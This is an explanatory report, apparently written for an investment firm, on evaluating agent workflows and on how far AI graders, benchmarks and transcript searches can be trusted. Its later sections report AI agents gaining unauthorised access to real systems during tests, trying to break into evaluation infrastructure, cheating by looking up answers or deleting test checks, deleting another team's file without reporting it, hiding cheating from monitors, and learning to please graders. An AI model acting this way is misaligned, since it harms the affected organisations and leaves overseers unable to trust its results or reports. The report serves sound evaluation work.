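General-purpose monitors can be useful against attacks but raise many false alarms. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which such monitors flagged about 70% of successful attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agent security, and 29.3% of harmless runs. If 1 run in 20 were an attack, only about 1 alarm in 9 would be real. Contracts written for one workflow may do better, but Elina's results show this isn't guaranteed.

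Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its task properly. In their review, Dantas and colleagues describe a study on τ-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, in which a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. The reviewers call this the verifier tax. This finding rests on one study, and the reviewers give seven of the field's nine main findings their lowest rating for certainty.

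How much time a check adds depends on what it has to do. In *Protecting Shared Agent Workflows from Invalidation Attacks* (2026), agents' records carried digital signatures, and the system verified both the signatures and the records' meaning. This added less than 14% to the average running time. Like other integrity checks, a signature would not have flagged 440, because the Researcher did write that number.

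The firm can measure most of this before it lets any gate stop a run. Elina's experiment included a mode in which the gates logged their findings and let the workflow continue. The firm could use the same mode on a few hundred past filings for which it already knows the right figures, and count how many wrong reports the gates would have stopped, how many wrong reports they would have let through, and how many correct reports they would have stopped.

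## How far AI graders can be trusted

A program can redo the Analyst's division, but it can't judge whether the Writer's paragraph gives a fair account of the company's year. That takes a reader, and when there are hundreds of reports, the reader is usually another language model. How far the firm can trust its marks depends on how often it passes bad reports and fails good ones. The firm can find that out only by having people mark some of the same reports.

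### What a grader gets and what it returns

*Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a basic AI grader as a function:

ŷ = J(x, C)

Here x is the work to be graded, C is the context supplied with it, and ŷ is the verdict. For the firm, x could be a draft report, and C could be the relevant pages of the filing plus a rubric, which is a list of criteria such as "the growth rate is for the year in the heading". The harness puts x and C into a prompt. The model usually writes out its reasoning and then gives its verdict in a fixed form that a program can collect, such as pass or fail. More elaborate graders are themselves agents and can open the filing or repeat a calculation before giving a verdict.

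A grader can score one report at a time or choose the better of two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), an early study of the method, notes that the number of pairs grows quickly, while single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the grading model changes. For 20 versions of a workflow, comparing every pair takes 190 comparisons per task, while scoring each version takes only 20 scores.

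An AI grader can judge all of a rubric's criteria in one request or each criterion in a separate request. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) mainly used separate requests in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. This is meant to prevent a halo effect, where a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the others.

### The same verdict twice

A grader is consistent if it gives the same report the same verdict each time, and valid if the verdict is right. A consistent grader may not be valid: one that passes every report is perfectly consistent, but wrong about every report that should fail.

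A grader's consistency is much easier to measure than its accuracy because it needs no human labels. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), rerunning an unchanged set of tests typically changed the result by at most one case. But people had scored only 15 of the 54 code samples used to test the quality grader. A model calibrated on those scores had labelled the other 39, so good agreement with the labels would mostly mean that the grader agreed with another model.

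Rao and Callison-Burch compared graders with human labels on 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion. The graders included three current low-priced language models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash) and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities without written reasoning. On all seven sets of texts that used graded scales, these four agreed with one another more than with the human labels. For one set of chatbot replies, their average agreement (weighted kappa) was 0.66 with each other and 0.31 with the human labels.

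On those replies, a program that gave every reply the same score would have matched the human label 60% of the time, while the three language models matched it 39% to 55% of the time. The security jury had also done worse than a constant answer, so the firm should work out how well a constant answer would do before judging its own grader's results.

Some of the disagreement may come from noise in the human labels and from differences in instructions. In this study, the people had followed each benchmark's original instructions, while the models read rubrics that Rao and Callison-Burch had rewritten. The graders did better on two sets with yes-or-no criteria, where the language models were right 70–80% of the time, though such questions are also easier to get right by guessing.

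### Which way graders lean

Some of the mistakes AI graders make are consistent biases, the best known of which is being swayed by the order of the options. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton), which tests research judgment and is described later in this section, found that swapping two proposals could change a model's stated preference by up to 25 percentage points. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), nine models compared pairs of chatbot replies, and all nine leaned towards the reply labelled A, although the prompt warned them against this.

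Averaging a grader's scores over both orders of presentation removes the direct effect of order, but it doesn't make the grader better at telling the two responses apart. In Baig and colleagues' test, the models whose scores changed most with order also tended to be less accurate after averaging.

Graders can also be too strict. Jev and the three language models gave lower average marks than people did on six of the seven graded sets. On essays by language learners, GPT-5.6 Luna chose the same level as the human label 14% of the time, whereas individual human raters matched the average of their colleagues 51% of the time. Consistent strictness does little harm if the firm is only comparing two workflows, but it matters a great deal if the firm sends out every report that scores at least 4.

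Earlier research also found that graders favour long answers and their own writing. The firm can test for a bias towards length by adding a harmless paragraph to some reports and grading them again.

### When the answer is right and the working is wrong

A grader that marks the answer should pass the run in which the Analyst used the profit row and still got 15%, while one that marks the reasoning should fail it. If 80 runs in 100 give the right figure, but 8 of those are right by luck, a perfect answer grader will report 80% without identifying the 8 runs most likely to go wrong on the next company.

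An answer key is enough to mark the answer, but to mark the reasoning, the grader needs the filing, the logged calculation and a criterion for each step, including which row and year the Analyst used and whether the conclusion follows. The rubric also has to cover cases that two sensible graders could mark differently, such as when the Analyst receives a wrong figure, 440, but reasons well from it and correctly calculates 4.5%.

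Reasoning seems harder to mark than answers, since the security jury marked it badly even with the reference answers. One possible reason is that an argument looks sound when its conclusion is correct. The firm could hide the final figure from the grader, ask about one step at a time, and check on some hand-marked runs whether this helps. In any case, the firm needs separate human labels for the reasoning, because a grader's accuracy on answers does not indicate its accuracy on steps.

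Asking graders to reason for longer has had mixed results. When Kohli told nine graders to think step by step, the accuracy of their majority vote fell from 72.0% to 69.2%. In *TASTE*, more reasoning raised the accuracy of Claude Fable 5 from 48% to 60%, but no other model improved in both formats tested. The explanation a grader gives for its verdict also may not reflect how it reached that verdict.

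### Correcting a pass rate

The firm can correct the overall pass rate if it knows how often its grader is wrong. It needs the grader's sensitivity (the share of good reports that it passes) and specificity (the share of bad reports that it fails), both measured on reports that people have marked.

Let p be the true share of good reports. The grader passes most of the good ones and some of the bad ones, so the pass rate it reports is

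observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With an observed pass rate of 0.80, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70, this is 0.50 ÷ 0.60, or about 0.83. For 1,000 reports, the numbers behind it are:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good reports | 750 | 83 | 833 |
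| Bad reports | 50 | 117 | 167 |
| Total | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |

Although 133 individual verdicts were wrong, the observed rate was only 3 points off because the two kinds of mistake partly cancelled out. The correction fixes the rate, but the firm still doesn't know which 50 of the 800 approved reports are bad.

The corrected figure is also uncertain. If the sensitivity and specificity come from 150 good and 50 bad reports that people marked, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 75% to 92%. Most of that width comes from error in the sensitivity, which the formula magnifies by dividing by 0.60.

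The firm could instead pick 200 of the 1,000 reports at random, have people label them, and ignore the AI grader. That would give a narrower interval, about 5 points either way. So the formula is mainly useful when the human labels come from older reports, or from a set with a larger share of bad reports.

The firm can get some benefit from the grader by taking the human pass rate on the 200 reports and adjusting it if the grader's marks show that this sample was easier or harder than the rest. By a standard statistical result, this reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by at most the square of the correlation between the grader's verdicts and the human ones. With the numbers above, that is about 31%, so 200 human labels would at best give as precise an estimate as roughly 290 without the grader, however many reports the grader reads.

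A more general limit applies when a grader is no more capable than the model it grades. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2025, as Kohli recounts, that no correction method can then cut the human labels needed by more than half. This is a problem for anyone evaluating the newest models, because no better grader exists. A firm that grades a cheap Writer with a much stronger model isn't bound by this limit and may save more than half of the labels.

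### When the grader's error rates move

The correction assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on new reports as on the ones people marked. The rates can change even if nobody modifies the grader.

Suppose 100 of the 167 bad reports name the wrong company and the other 67 use a figure from the wrong column. The grader catches 90% of the first kind and 40% of the second, for an overall specificity of 0.70. The firm then adds a gate that fixes every wrong name, leaving 933 good reports and 67 bad ones. The grader passes 840 of the good reports and 40 of the bad, or 88% overall. The formula still assumes a specificity of 0.70, so it estimates that 96.7% of the reports are good when the true share is 93.3%, and the firm believes 33 bad reports remain when there are 67.

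*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the grader's error rates into the estimate and lets those rates differ between kinds of output. This would help here if the firm had enough human labels for each kind of mistake, but it will have the fewest labels for rare mistakes.

The rates can also change when the system under test changes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used one model's answers to multiple-choice questions as the key for marking other models. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the grader, because a wrong answer counted as correct when the grader had picked it too. Models from the grader's own provider often gained the most. Models more accurate than the grader lost marks on questions they got right and the grader got wrong.

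A grader with the filing in front of it isn't limited to its own answers, so these effects may be smaller for the firm. But if the firm replaces its Writer with a newer model from the grader's vendor, the score could rise without any improvement in the reports. Kim, Garg and colleagues therefore advise calibrating each pair of grader and graded model on real answers. (A model trained to please graders is a harder case still.)

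Sometimes the formula gives an impossible result, which shows that something is wrong. With a sensitivity of 0.90, an observed pass rate of 0.93 gives a corrected rate of 105%. Either the sample was unrepresentative by chance or the error rates have changed. But most changes in the error rates give a believable result, as happened with the gate, so the firm needs to have people mark a fresh sample after each change to the workflow.

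### Nine graders worth two votes

One way to deal with an unreliable grader is to use several and take a vote. Voting works well if the graders make different mistakes, and Kohli measured how much mistakes differ between models from different companies.

The nine graders were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-32B, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which come from seven model families. The main task was natural language inference, in which the grader reads two statements and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, the first statement might be that a company opened three shops in May, and the second that the company is growing. People disagree about such cases, so Kohli used 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people, and took the most common label for each item as correct.

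Kohli calculated the correlation φ between the errors of each pair of graders. This correlation is 0 if one grader's mistakes don't help predict the other's, and 1 if both always fail on the same items. The average over all 36 pairs was 0.391.

The effective number of votes follows from how much an average varies. If k graders have the same error variance σ² and every pair has correlation φ, the variance of their average is

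σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k

Independent graders would have a variance of σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For nine graders, this is 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18. The first five already provide 1.96 votes. If new graders were just as correlated with the others, adding more could never raise the total above 1/φ, about 2.6.

The vote was right on 72.0% of items. Kohli also simulated a vote in which the graders made their mistakes independently of one another. Each grader kept its own pattern of mistakes, including making more of them on items where people disagreed. The simulated vote was right about 94% of the time.

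Unanimous verdicts were weaker evidence than they would be from equally good graders who erred independently, because such graders would almost never all agree on a wrong label. All nine graders gave the same label on 319 items, and that label was right on 290 of them (90.9%) and wrong on 29.

The other datasets gave similar results:

| Task | Effective votes | Panel of nine | Best single grader | Expected if independent |
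|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (inference) | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI (inference) | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI (choosing an explanation) | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench (choosing a reply) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Choosing graders from different vendors barely helped. Correlations averaged about 0.44 within a model family and 0.39 across families, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes didn't help much either. Even when Kohli used the correct labels to give the more accurate graders more weight, the stable methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and the independent one.

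The study's main weakness is its answer key, because at least 80% of people chose the same label on only 179 of the 1,000 main items. On the rest, a grader can be marked wrong for a reading that many people share, and nine graders that all choose that reading will seem to make the same mistake. This probably explains part of the correlation but not most of it. On the 179 clearer items the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes, and RewardBench, which has fixed right answers, gave the lowest figure in the table. Kohli also found that panels of ten people would have been worth 4 to 6 votes, but that comparison favours people because their own labels define the right answer.

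All four tasks ask for a choice from two or three options, and graders might make more varied mistakes when marking a long report. The graders also predate the current models, but there isn't much reason to expect newer ones to be more independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues looked at 71 models on one leaderboard and found that when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Some wrong options are more plausible than others, which explains part of the excess. But more accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

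Rao and Callison-Burch found the same tendency in 2026 models. When Jev was confidently wrong, 96% of the language models' verdicts repeated its answer, compared with the 50% expected if errors were independent. Each vendor's more expensive model repeated those errors too. The confident errors may include many cases where the human label was dubious, so the true overlap could be lower.

### What a panel is still good for

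Kohli compares the panel with the best single grader, but a firm doesn't know which grader is best until people have marked some reports. The nine graders averaged 67.5% accuracy on the main task, so the vote beat a grader picked at random by 4.5 points on average. An earlier study by Verga and colleagues favoured panels of smaller models over one large grader on six datasets. Kohli considers the two results compatible because the earlier study compared its panels with the average grader.

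A vote also protects against one grader's peculiarities. If the Writer runs on a Claude model, a panel of graders from three vendors limits the effect of any one vendor's favouritism, even if the panel's effective number of votes is low.

A panel may be most useful for deciding what people should read. On the 681 items where Kohli's graders disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time, compared with 90.9% on the unanimous ones. The firm could send every split verdict to a person, but it would still need to check a sample of the unanimous reports, because those contain the mistakes that all the graders share.

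Disagreement between graders can reveal a problem without any human labels. If two graders give opposite verdicts on 30 of 100 reports, at least one of them is wrong each time. Together they have made at least 30 mistakes, so they can't both be more than 85% accurate. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) turns this reasoning into an automatic alarm, which goes off if no possible answer key would let all the graders meet a required standard. The alarm can't identify which grader is at fault, and it won't go off if they all agree on the same mistake.

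For most firms, two or three graders will be enough. If the correlation between graders is 0.39, three are worth about 1.7 independent votes, and the money for another six would be better spent on human labels. Kohli estimates that 200 labelled items are enough to measure the effective number of votes. The graders should vote separately, because debate can make their answers even more alike. Giving them different evidence might help more than using models from different vendors. For example, one grader could check a figure in the filing while a program checks it against the company's machine-readable data, so a garbled table doesn't mislead both.

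### Judging research proposals

Some work, such as AI safety research, has no answer key, and experts disagree about what is good. Developers would like models to take over part of that research. In August 2026 Baig and colleagues published TASTE, which tests whether a model can pick the better of two research proposals.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored them from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues then kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while strongly confident about both, and treated that researcher's preference as the correct answer.

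Other researchers' scores agreed with it an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The other models, including recent ones such as Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, agreed less often, down to 41%, and none was clearly different from chance. With only 92 pairs, even 60% is just above what guessing could produce.

One cause of the errors is that models give too much weight to the question a proposal was meant to answer. This goes against the rubric that both the models and the researchers were given. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs written for the same question, but there were only 18 such pairs, so the gain was about three more correct answers.

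The researchers' own judgments weren't very stable either. Before the discussions, two researchers agreed about which proposal was better 53% of the time, barely above chance. After discussion, agreement rose to 68% for strongly confident judgments, and it rose further when Baig and colleagues counted only pairs with a large gap in scores. The 77% therefore applies to the clearest cases, and people would do worse on typical ones. The researchers had about six minutes per proposal before the discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* objected that neither the researchers nor the models had enough to form a considered opinion.

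TASTE also can't show whether the preferred proposals would have led to better research, because nobody carried them out. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) came closer to measuring this by giving models a fixed research problem and having them design one experiment after another, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments and reported the results. Claude Opus 5.5's experiments needed less than half as much compute as the human experts' to reach the same score. The confidence interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37 times as efficient, and there were only eight tasks.

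One important difference between the two tests is that in TasteVal a model finds out whether its idea worked and can try another. A poor score on TASTE therefore means that models can't yet replace researchers' opinions of proposals that nobody has tried, not that they have bad research judgment in general. Some statements in the firm's reports, such as "revenue grew by 15%", can be checked by a grader against the filing. Others, such as "the company is well placed for next year", are closer to research proposals, and the firm should have people mark more of those.

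## Where evaluation pipelines go wrong

Suppose the investment firm runs its workflow once on each of 50 old filings, the grader marks 45 of the growth figures correct, and the firm tells clients that the workflow is 90% accurate. That claim could be wrong even with a perfect grader. The answer key may contain mistakes, the agents may have found the answers without working them out, and with only 50 runs, chance could have changed the score considerably.

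### Wrong keys and broken tasks

The employee who prepares the answer key can misread a column as easily as the Researcher can, and the grader will then fail a correct report. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) ran into this in *TheoPhysEval*, which tested agents on 50 unpublished problems in theoretical physics, each from a specialist who had already worked out the answer. The best agent, GPT-6 Astra running in Codex, solved 49. Several of those answers had seemed wrong until the specialists found and corrected subtle errors in their own solutions.

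Rechecking an answer key only where a strong agent disagrees with it can raise the agent's score but never lower it. If the agent's answer and the key contain the same mistake, nobody rechecks it. The physics answers were hard to guess, so an accidental match is unlikely. But some specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems, and an agent could make the same mistake as one of those tools. The firm should therefore recheck some of the figures its grader passed as well as the ones it failed.

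A task can also have more than one reasonable answer. After the final runs, an automated analysis found that two of the physics prompts hadn't fully specified their conventions. Chandra and colleagues expanded the answer key to accept the conventions the agents had used, but a future agent might choose another. The firm would have the same problem if a task called for "revenue growth" without specifying whether to use last year's original or restated figure.

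Chandra and colleagues avoided AI graders by asking for numerical answers, which a program could mark. When the answer to a problem was a formula, they gave the agent values to put into it. But *PHYRD* (2026), another physics benchmark, points out that a matching number doesn't establish that the argument behind it is valid. A check of the number alone would have passed the Analyst that used the profit row and still got 15%.

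Many of these problems were already known in 2025, when Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, published a checklist for tests of agents. It separates two conditions:

- Task validity means that an agent can succeed at the task if, and only if, it has the ability the test is meant to measure.
- Outcome validity means that the test reports a success if, and only if, the agent succeeded.

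An assessment of ten popular benchmarks found flaws in task validity in seven and flaws in outcome validity in seven. One of the ten, τ-bench, includes requests that an airline's agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A program that returned nothing passed those tasks and scored 38% overall, while an agent running on GPT-4o scored 35%. On SWE-Lancer, an agent could score 100% without completing a single task. Flaws can also lower scores, as in WebArena, where limits on how often agents could contact a website stopped some of them from finishing.

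### A sandbox connected to the internet

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The same outside partner had built all four tests. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None specified which systems belonged to the exercise.

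Saying in a prompt that a test is offline doesn't disconnect the computer. The harness could have checked the isolation by trying to reach an outside address before each run and stopping the test if it succeeded. Some tests should have internet access, so the tester has to know which kind is running. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in a test where AISI had deliberately given the model internet access.

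The mistake also made the results hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgment in September, after its researchers restarted Claude Mythos 5 from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer signs that the systems were real didn't meaningfully change what the model did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown individual tool results without the earlier context, were much more likely to recognise a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and had been reckless.

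A faulty environment can also make a task impossible. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes a test that the institute had accidentally misconfigured so that no honest solution existed. The model kept looking for another way to succeed and eventually tried to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, which set off a security alert. At the firm, the equivalent might be a test filing that is missing the page with last year's revenue. The right response is to report that the figure isn't available, but if the answer key still lists 15%, the grader will fail that response and pass a lucky guess.

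### Finding the answer instead of working it out

Another weakness of the firm's test is that it uses old filings, so the Researcher's web search may find a news article that gives the growth rate. On the day a company publishes a new filing, there may be no such article yet, and the workflow will have to work out the growth rate itself, which the test did not require.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found examples in its own tests of what it calls solution contamination, where an agent can look up the answer to a task. In three runs of a cybersecurity benchmark, GPT-5 found the answer in solutions posted online. In another case, CAISI's staff had left an answer in a configuration file that the agents could open. CAISI also found grader gaming, where an agent satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. On a set of 498 software bugs, o4-mini passed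 five tasks by removing checks from the code or adding code that worked only for the tests.

A later audit found far more cheating. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models 23 cybersecurity tasks under three different prompts and audited all 1,518 runs. With the ordinary prompt, agents passed 41.5% of tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating. Counting those passes as failures lowers the average pass rate to 26.1%.

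Kouremetis contrasts this with an earlier finding, from the agency that includes CAISI, of cheating in 0.3% of logs. The two percentages have different denominators, so it is fairer to compare the 0.3% with cheated passes as a share of all Kouremetis's runs with the ordinary prompt. That share was about 15% (41.5 − 26.1), still far above 0.3%. Newer models may partly explain the gap, since CAISI found successful answer searches only among the more recent models it tested. The 26.1% may also understate what the agents can do, because an agent that looked up an answer might have been able to work it out.

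The strictest prompt against cheating, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned of automatic failure, cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But eight models still passed some tasks by cheating, and agents shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. Kouremetis also reports that the prompts against cheating increased it in four models, though some of those increases could be chance because there was only one run per task and prompt.

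AISI found that every model it examined sometimes tried to cheat, with no clear trend as models became more capable. Cheating rates vary widely among the newest models. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports much higher rates for Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report the deletion.

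The large differences are informative, but the small ones may not be. Claude Opus 5.5's score of 4.1%, for example, has a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. An average over 25 scenarios also hides where the cheating happened. A model that always cheats in one scenario and never in the others scores 4%, as does a model that cheats once in every 25 runs of each scenario. The firm could avoid the first model's cheating by not giving it that kind of task. Vaid found that agents copy one another's cheats, so the firm needs to test the whole workflow as well as the models in it.

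### Recognising a test and pleasing the grader

An agent that recognises a test may behave differently from how it would in real use. Anthropic ran into this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. The newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated, so the 30% doesn't show how often they would do the same thing to a real system.

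A model can recognise a test without writing that it has, so removing the runs in which it mentions being tested can leave in others where it knew. Anthropic treats silence as only weak evidence that a model is unaware of being tested. During training of Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

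Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) summarize that last result in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They wanted to know whether training teaches models to do what the grader rewards instead of what their developers intend. This is hard to observe because the two usually coincide. For example, an honest model and a model that expects the grader to reward honesty will give the same answers.

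To separate them, Højmark and colleagues made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse. Each copy then did a coding task in which it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The measure is

gap = R₁ − R₂

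where R₁ is how often the model breaks the promise when it believes the grader rewards finishing, and R₂ is how often it does so when it believes the grader rewards honesty. A model that follows the leadership would have a negative gap.

Using opposite preferences matters because, if the documents had described only what the grader wants, the model might have assumed that the developers wanted the same thing and changed its behaviour to please them. Højmark and colleagues also checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, using choices of coding style, and it identified the right party each time.

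They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in one training run. The gap between the two rates was 16 percentage points for an early version (40% and 24%) and 78 points for a late version (87% and 9%). The late version often wrote that it was choosing what the grader would reward. In a separate experiment on choices of coding style, training an open model to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

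The o3 run included no safety training, so these rates don't describe the model that OpenAI released. On the early version, both sets of documents lowered promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty. But side effects shared by both copies can't explain why the gap grew so much.

A model may therefore score highly on an evaluation only because it has learned what graders like. A Writer with this habit might attach a page number to every figure because graders reward page numbers, whether or not the page supports the figure. To detect this, the firm could keep a few checks out of everything it uses to improve the workflow and see whether the reports do as well on those. Telling an agent that the grader has some odd preference is a less reliable way to detect it. In one example, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between the grader's and the users' preferences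 as a test and chose what the users wanted.

### How much 45 out of 50 can show

Even if every task, key and run is sound, a score of 45 out of 50 has a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%. The score also doesn't show how reliable the workflow is on repeated use. If every run has a 90% chance of success and the runs are independent, the chance of eight successes in a row (pass^8) is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. But if the workflow always succeeds on 45 of the filings and always fails on the other five, perhaps because the conversion tool misreads their tables, it will succeed eight times in a row on 90% of the filings. One run per filing can't distinguish these cases, so the firm has to run the workflow several times on each filing.

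Repetition doesn't replace a larger set of filings, however. With T tasks and r runs of each, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error in the average) is

SE = √(B/T + W/(T × r))

Here B measures how much the chance of success differs between tasks, and W measures how much the result varies when the workflow repeats the same task. With 50 filings and one run each, the standard error is about 4.2 percentage points in both cases above. Eight runs per filing reduce it to 1.5 points if every filing has the same 90% chance of success. If the same five filings always fail, it stays at 4.2 points, because the extra runs only repeat the first results.

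A claim about rare failures needs many more runs. As in the earlier example of growth figures, it takes about 300 correct results in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%. The exact number comes from

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 298.1

The firm needs 299 independent runs with no failure. To allow one failure, it needs 473 runs, and to allow two, it needs 628. It should choose one of these plans before it starts, because a firm that kept starting a new set of 299 runs after each failure would eventually get a set with no failures from a workflow that wasn't good enough.

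Six runs on each of 50 filings would not count as 300 independent runs, because results from the same filing can be related. In the physics test, GLM 5.3, an open model, solved 21 problems with web access and 26 without. The difference came largely from a set of linked problems in which GLM made one sign error early and carried it through the rest, so it is weak evidence that searching the web made the model worse.

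Comparisons between systems have the same weakness. Chandra and colleagues ran each agent once to save time and money, and ask readers to allow for the uncertainty. When both had web access, Astra solved 49 problems, including all 46 that Claude Opus 5.5 solved. If two equally good agents differed on three problems, the same agent would solve all three a quarter of the time. The test is good evidence that both agents are very strong, but weak evidence that Astra is better.

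Choosing the best of many results creates a further bias. Suppose the firm tries 20 versions of its workflow on the 50 filings, and every version has a true success rate of 80%. If their scores vary independently, the best version will get about 45 right. The firm would then report a 90% success rate for a version that is no better than the others. It can avoid this by choosing a version on one set of filings and measuring its accuracy on another.

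### The same model in a different harness

A vendor might report that its model gets 95% of financial questions right, and the firm might get 80% when it tests the same model. The vendor's harness may give the model the whole filing and let it run code, while the firm's harness gives it a few extracted pages. Harnesses also differ in their instructions, time limits, retries, and how they shorten a long history. Some of these differences affect one model more than another, so changing the harness may change how two models rank.

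Opus 5.5 failed four problems with web access, but one of those failures happened because it repeatedly hit its output limit and produced no valid answer, not because of the physics. It solved the same problem without web access. Chandra and colleagues paired Opus with Claude Code and Astra with Codex, and acknowledge that other combinations of model and harness might do better. Their results therefore help a physicist choose between available products, but don't isolate the model's contribution.

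A claim about an evaluation result should state which models and harness the evaluation covered. For example, METR recorded an unusually high rate of detected cheating for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison covered only public models that METR had tested on one particular harness. The firm should run its own tests in the harness it will use for live reports and repeat them when it changes that harness.

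### Searching the transcripts

Someone has to read the agents' transcripts to find most of these problems, because the score doesn't reveal them. Search tools such as Docent and Inspect Scout make this practical for large collections. The reviewer describes a behaviour, such as an agent finding the growth rate in a news article, and a language model looks for transcripts that contain it. A person then reads the matches. CAISI built its own tool of this kind and had people confirm each case of successful cheating that it reported.

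A search for incidents can miss some. For its July disclosure, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents. In August, while collecting material for METR, it discovered that the search had missed some transcripts from tests with internet access, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts to Claude for review. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

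What an agent writes can also mislead a search tool. Anthropic found that its new monitors for reasoning traces would have missed what Mythos 5 did, because the model claimed to be in a simulation. AISI found that models often cheated without discussing it in their traces. When AISI asked them afterwards, they didn't reliably admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. It would be sensible to search the actions and tool results alone as well as the full transcript.

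To estimate how many problems a search misses, the reviewer can read a random sample of the transcripts it didn't flag. If a sample of 300 contains no problems, probably fewer than 1% of the unflagged transcripts do. For the firm, with perhaps 1,000 transcripts, that means at most about 10 missed cases. In a collection of 481 million it could mean millions, so a random sample is of little use for rare incidents. The reviewer can instead test the search on cases that people have already identified. AISI did this with examples of cheating it had found by hand, and still treats its results as a lower bound.

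### Tasks with known results

Evaluators can design tests that make cheating easier to detect. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in programming tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes one, so it can measure cheating without relying on an AI grader's opinion. It detects only the planted shortcuts, so evaluators still need to search the transcripts for others.

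Zhu and colleagues recommend running an oracle solver, a program that already has the solution, to show that the task can be solved and that the grader accepts a correct answer. The firm should also run a workflow that always returns an empty report, which should score zero unless a task calls for no report. Zhu and colleagues also advise looking for odd patterns. If agents keep failing an easy task, it may be impossible, and if they succeed only on hard tasks, those tasks may have a shortcut. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

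### Counting the different kinds of failure

The firm's transcripts might show that the 45 passes and 5 failures came about like this:

| What happened | Marked right | Marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The workflow did the task and the mark was correct | 41 | 2 |
| The workflow was right but the answer key was wrong | 0 | 1 |
| An agent found the growth rate in a news article | 4 | 0 |
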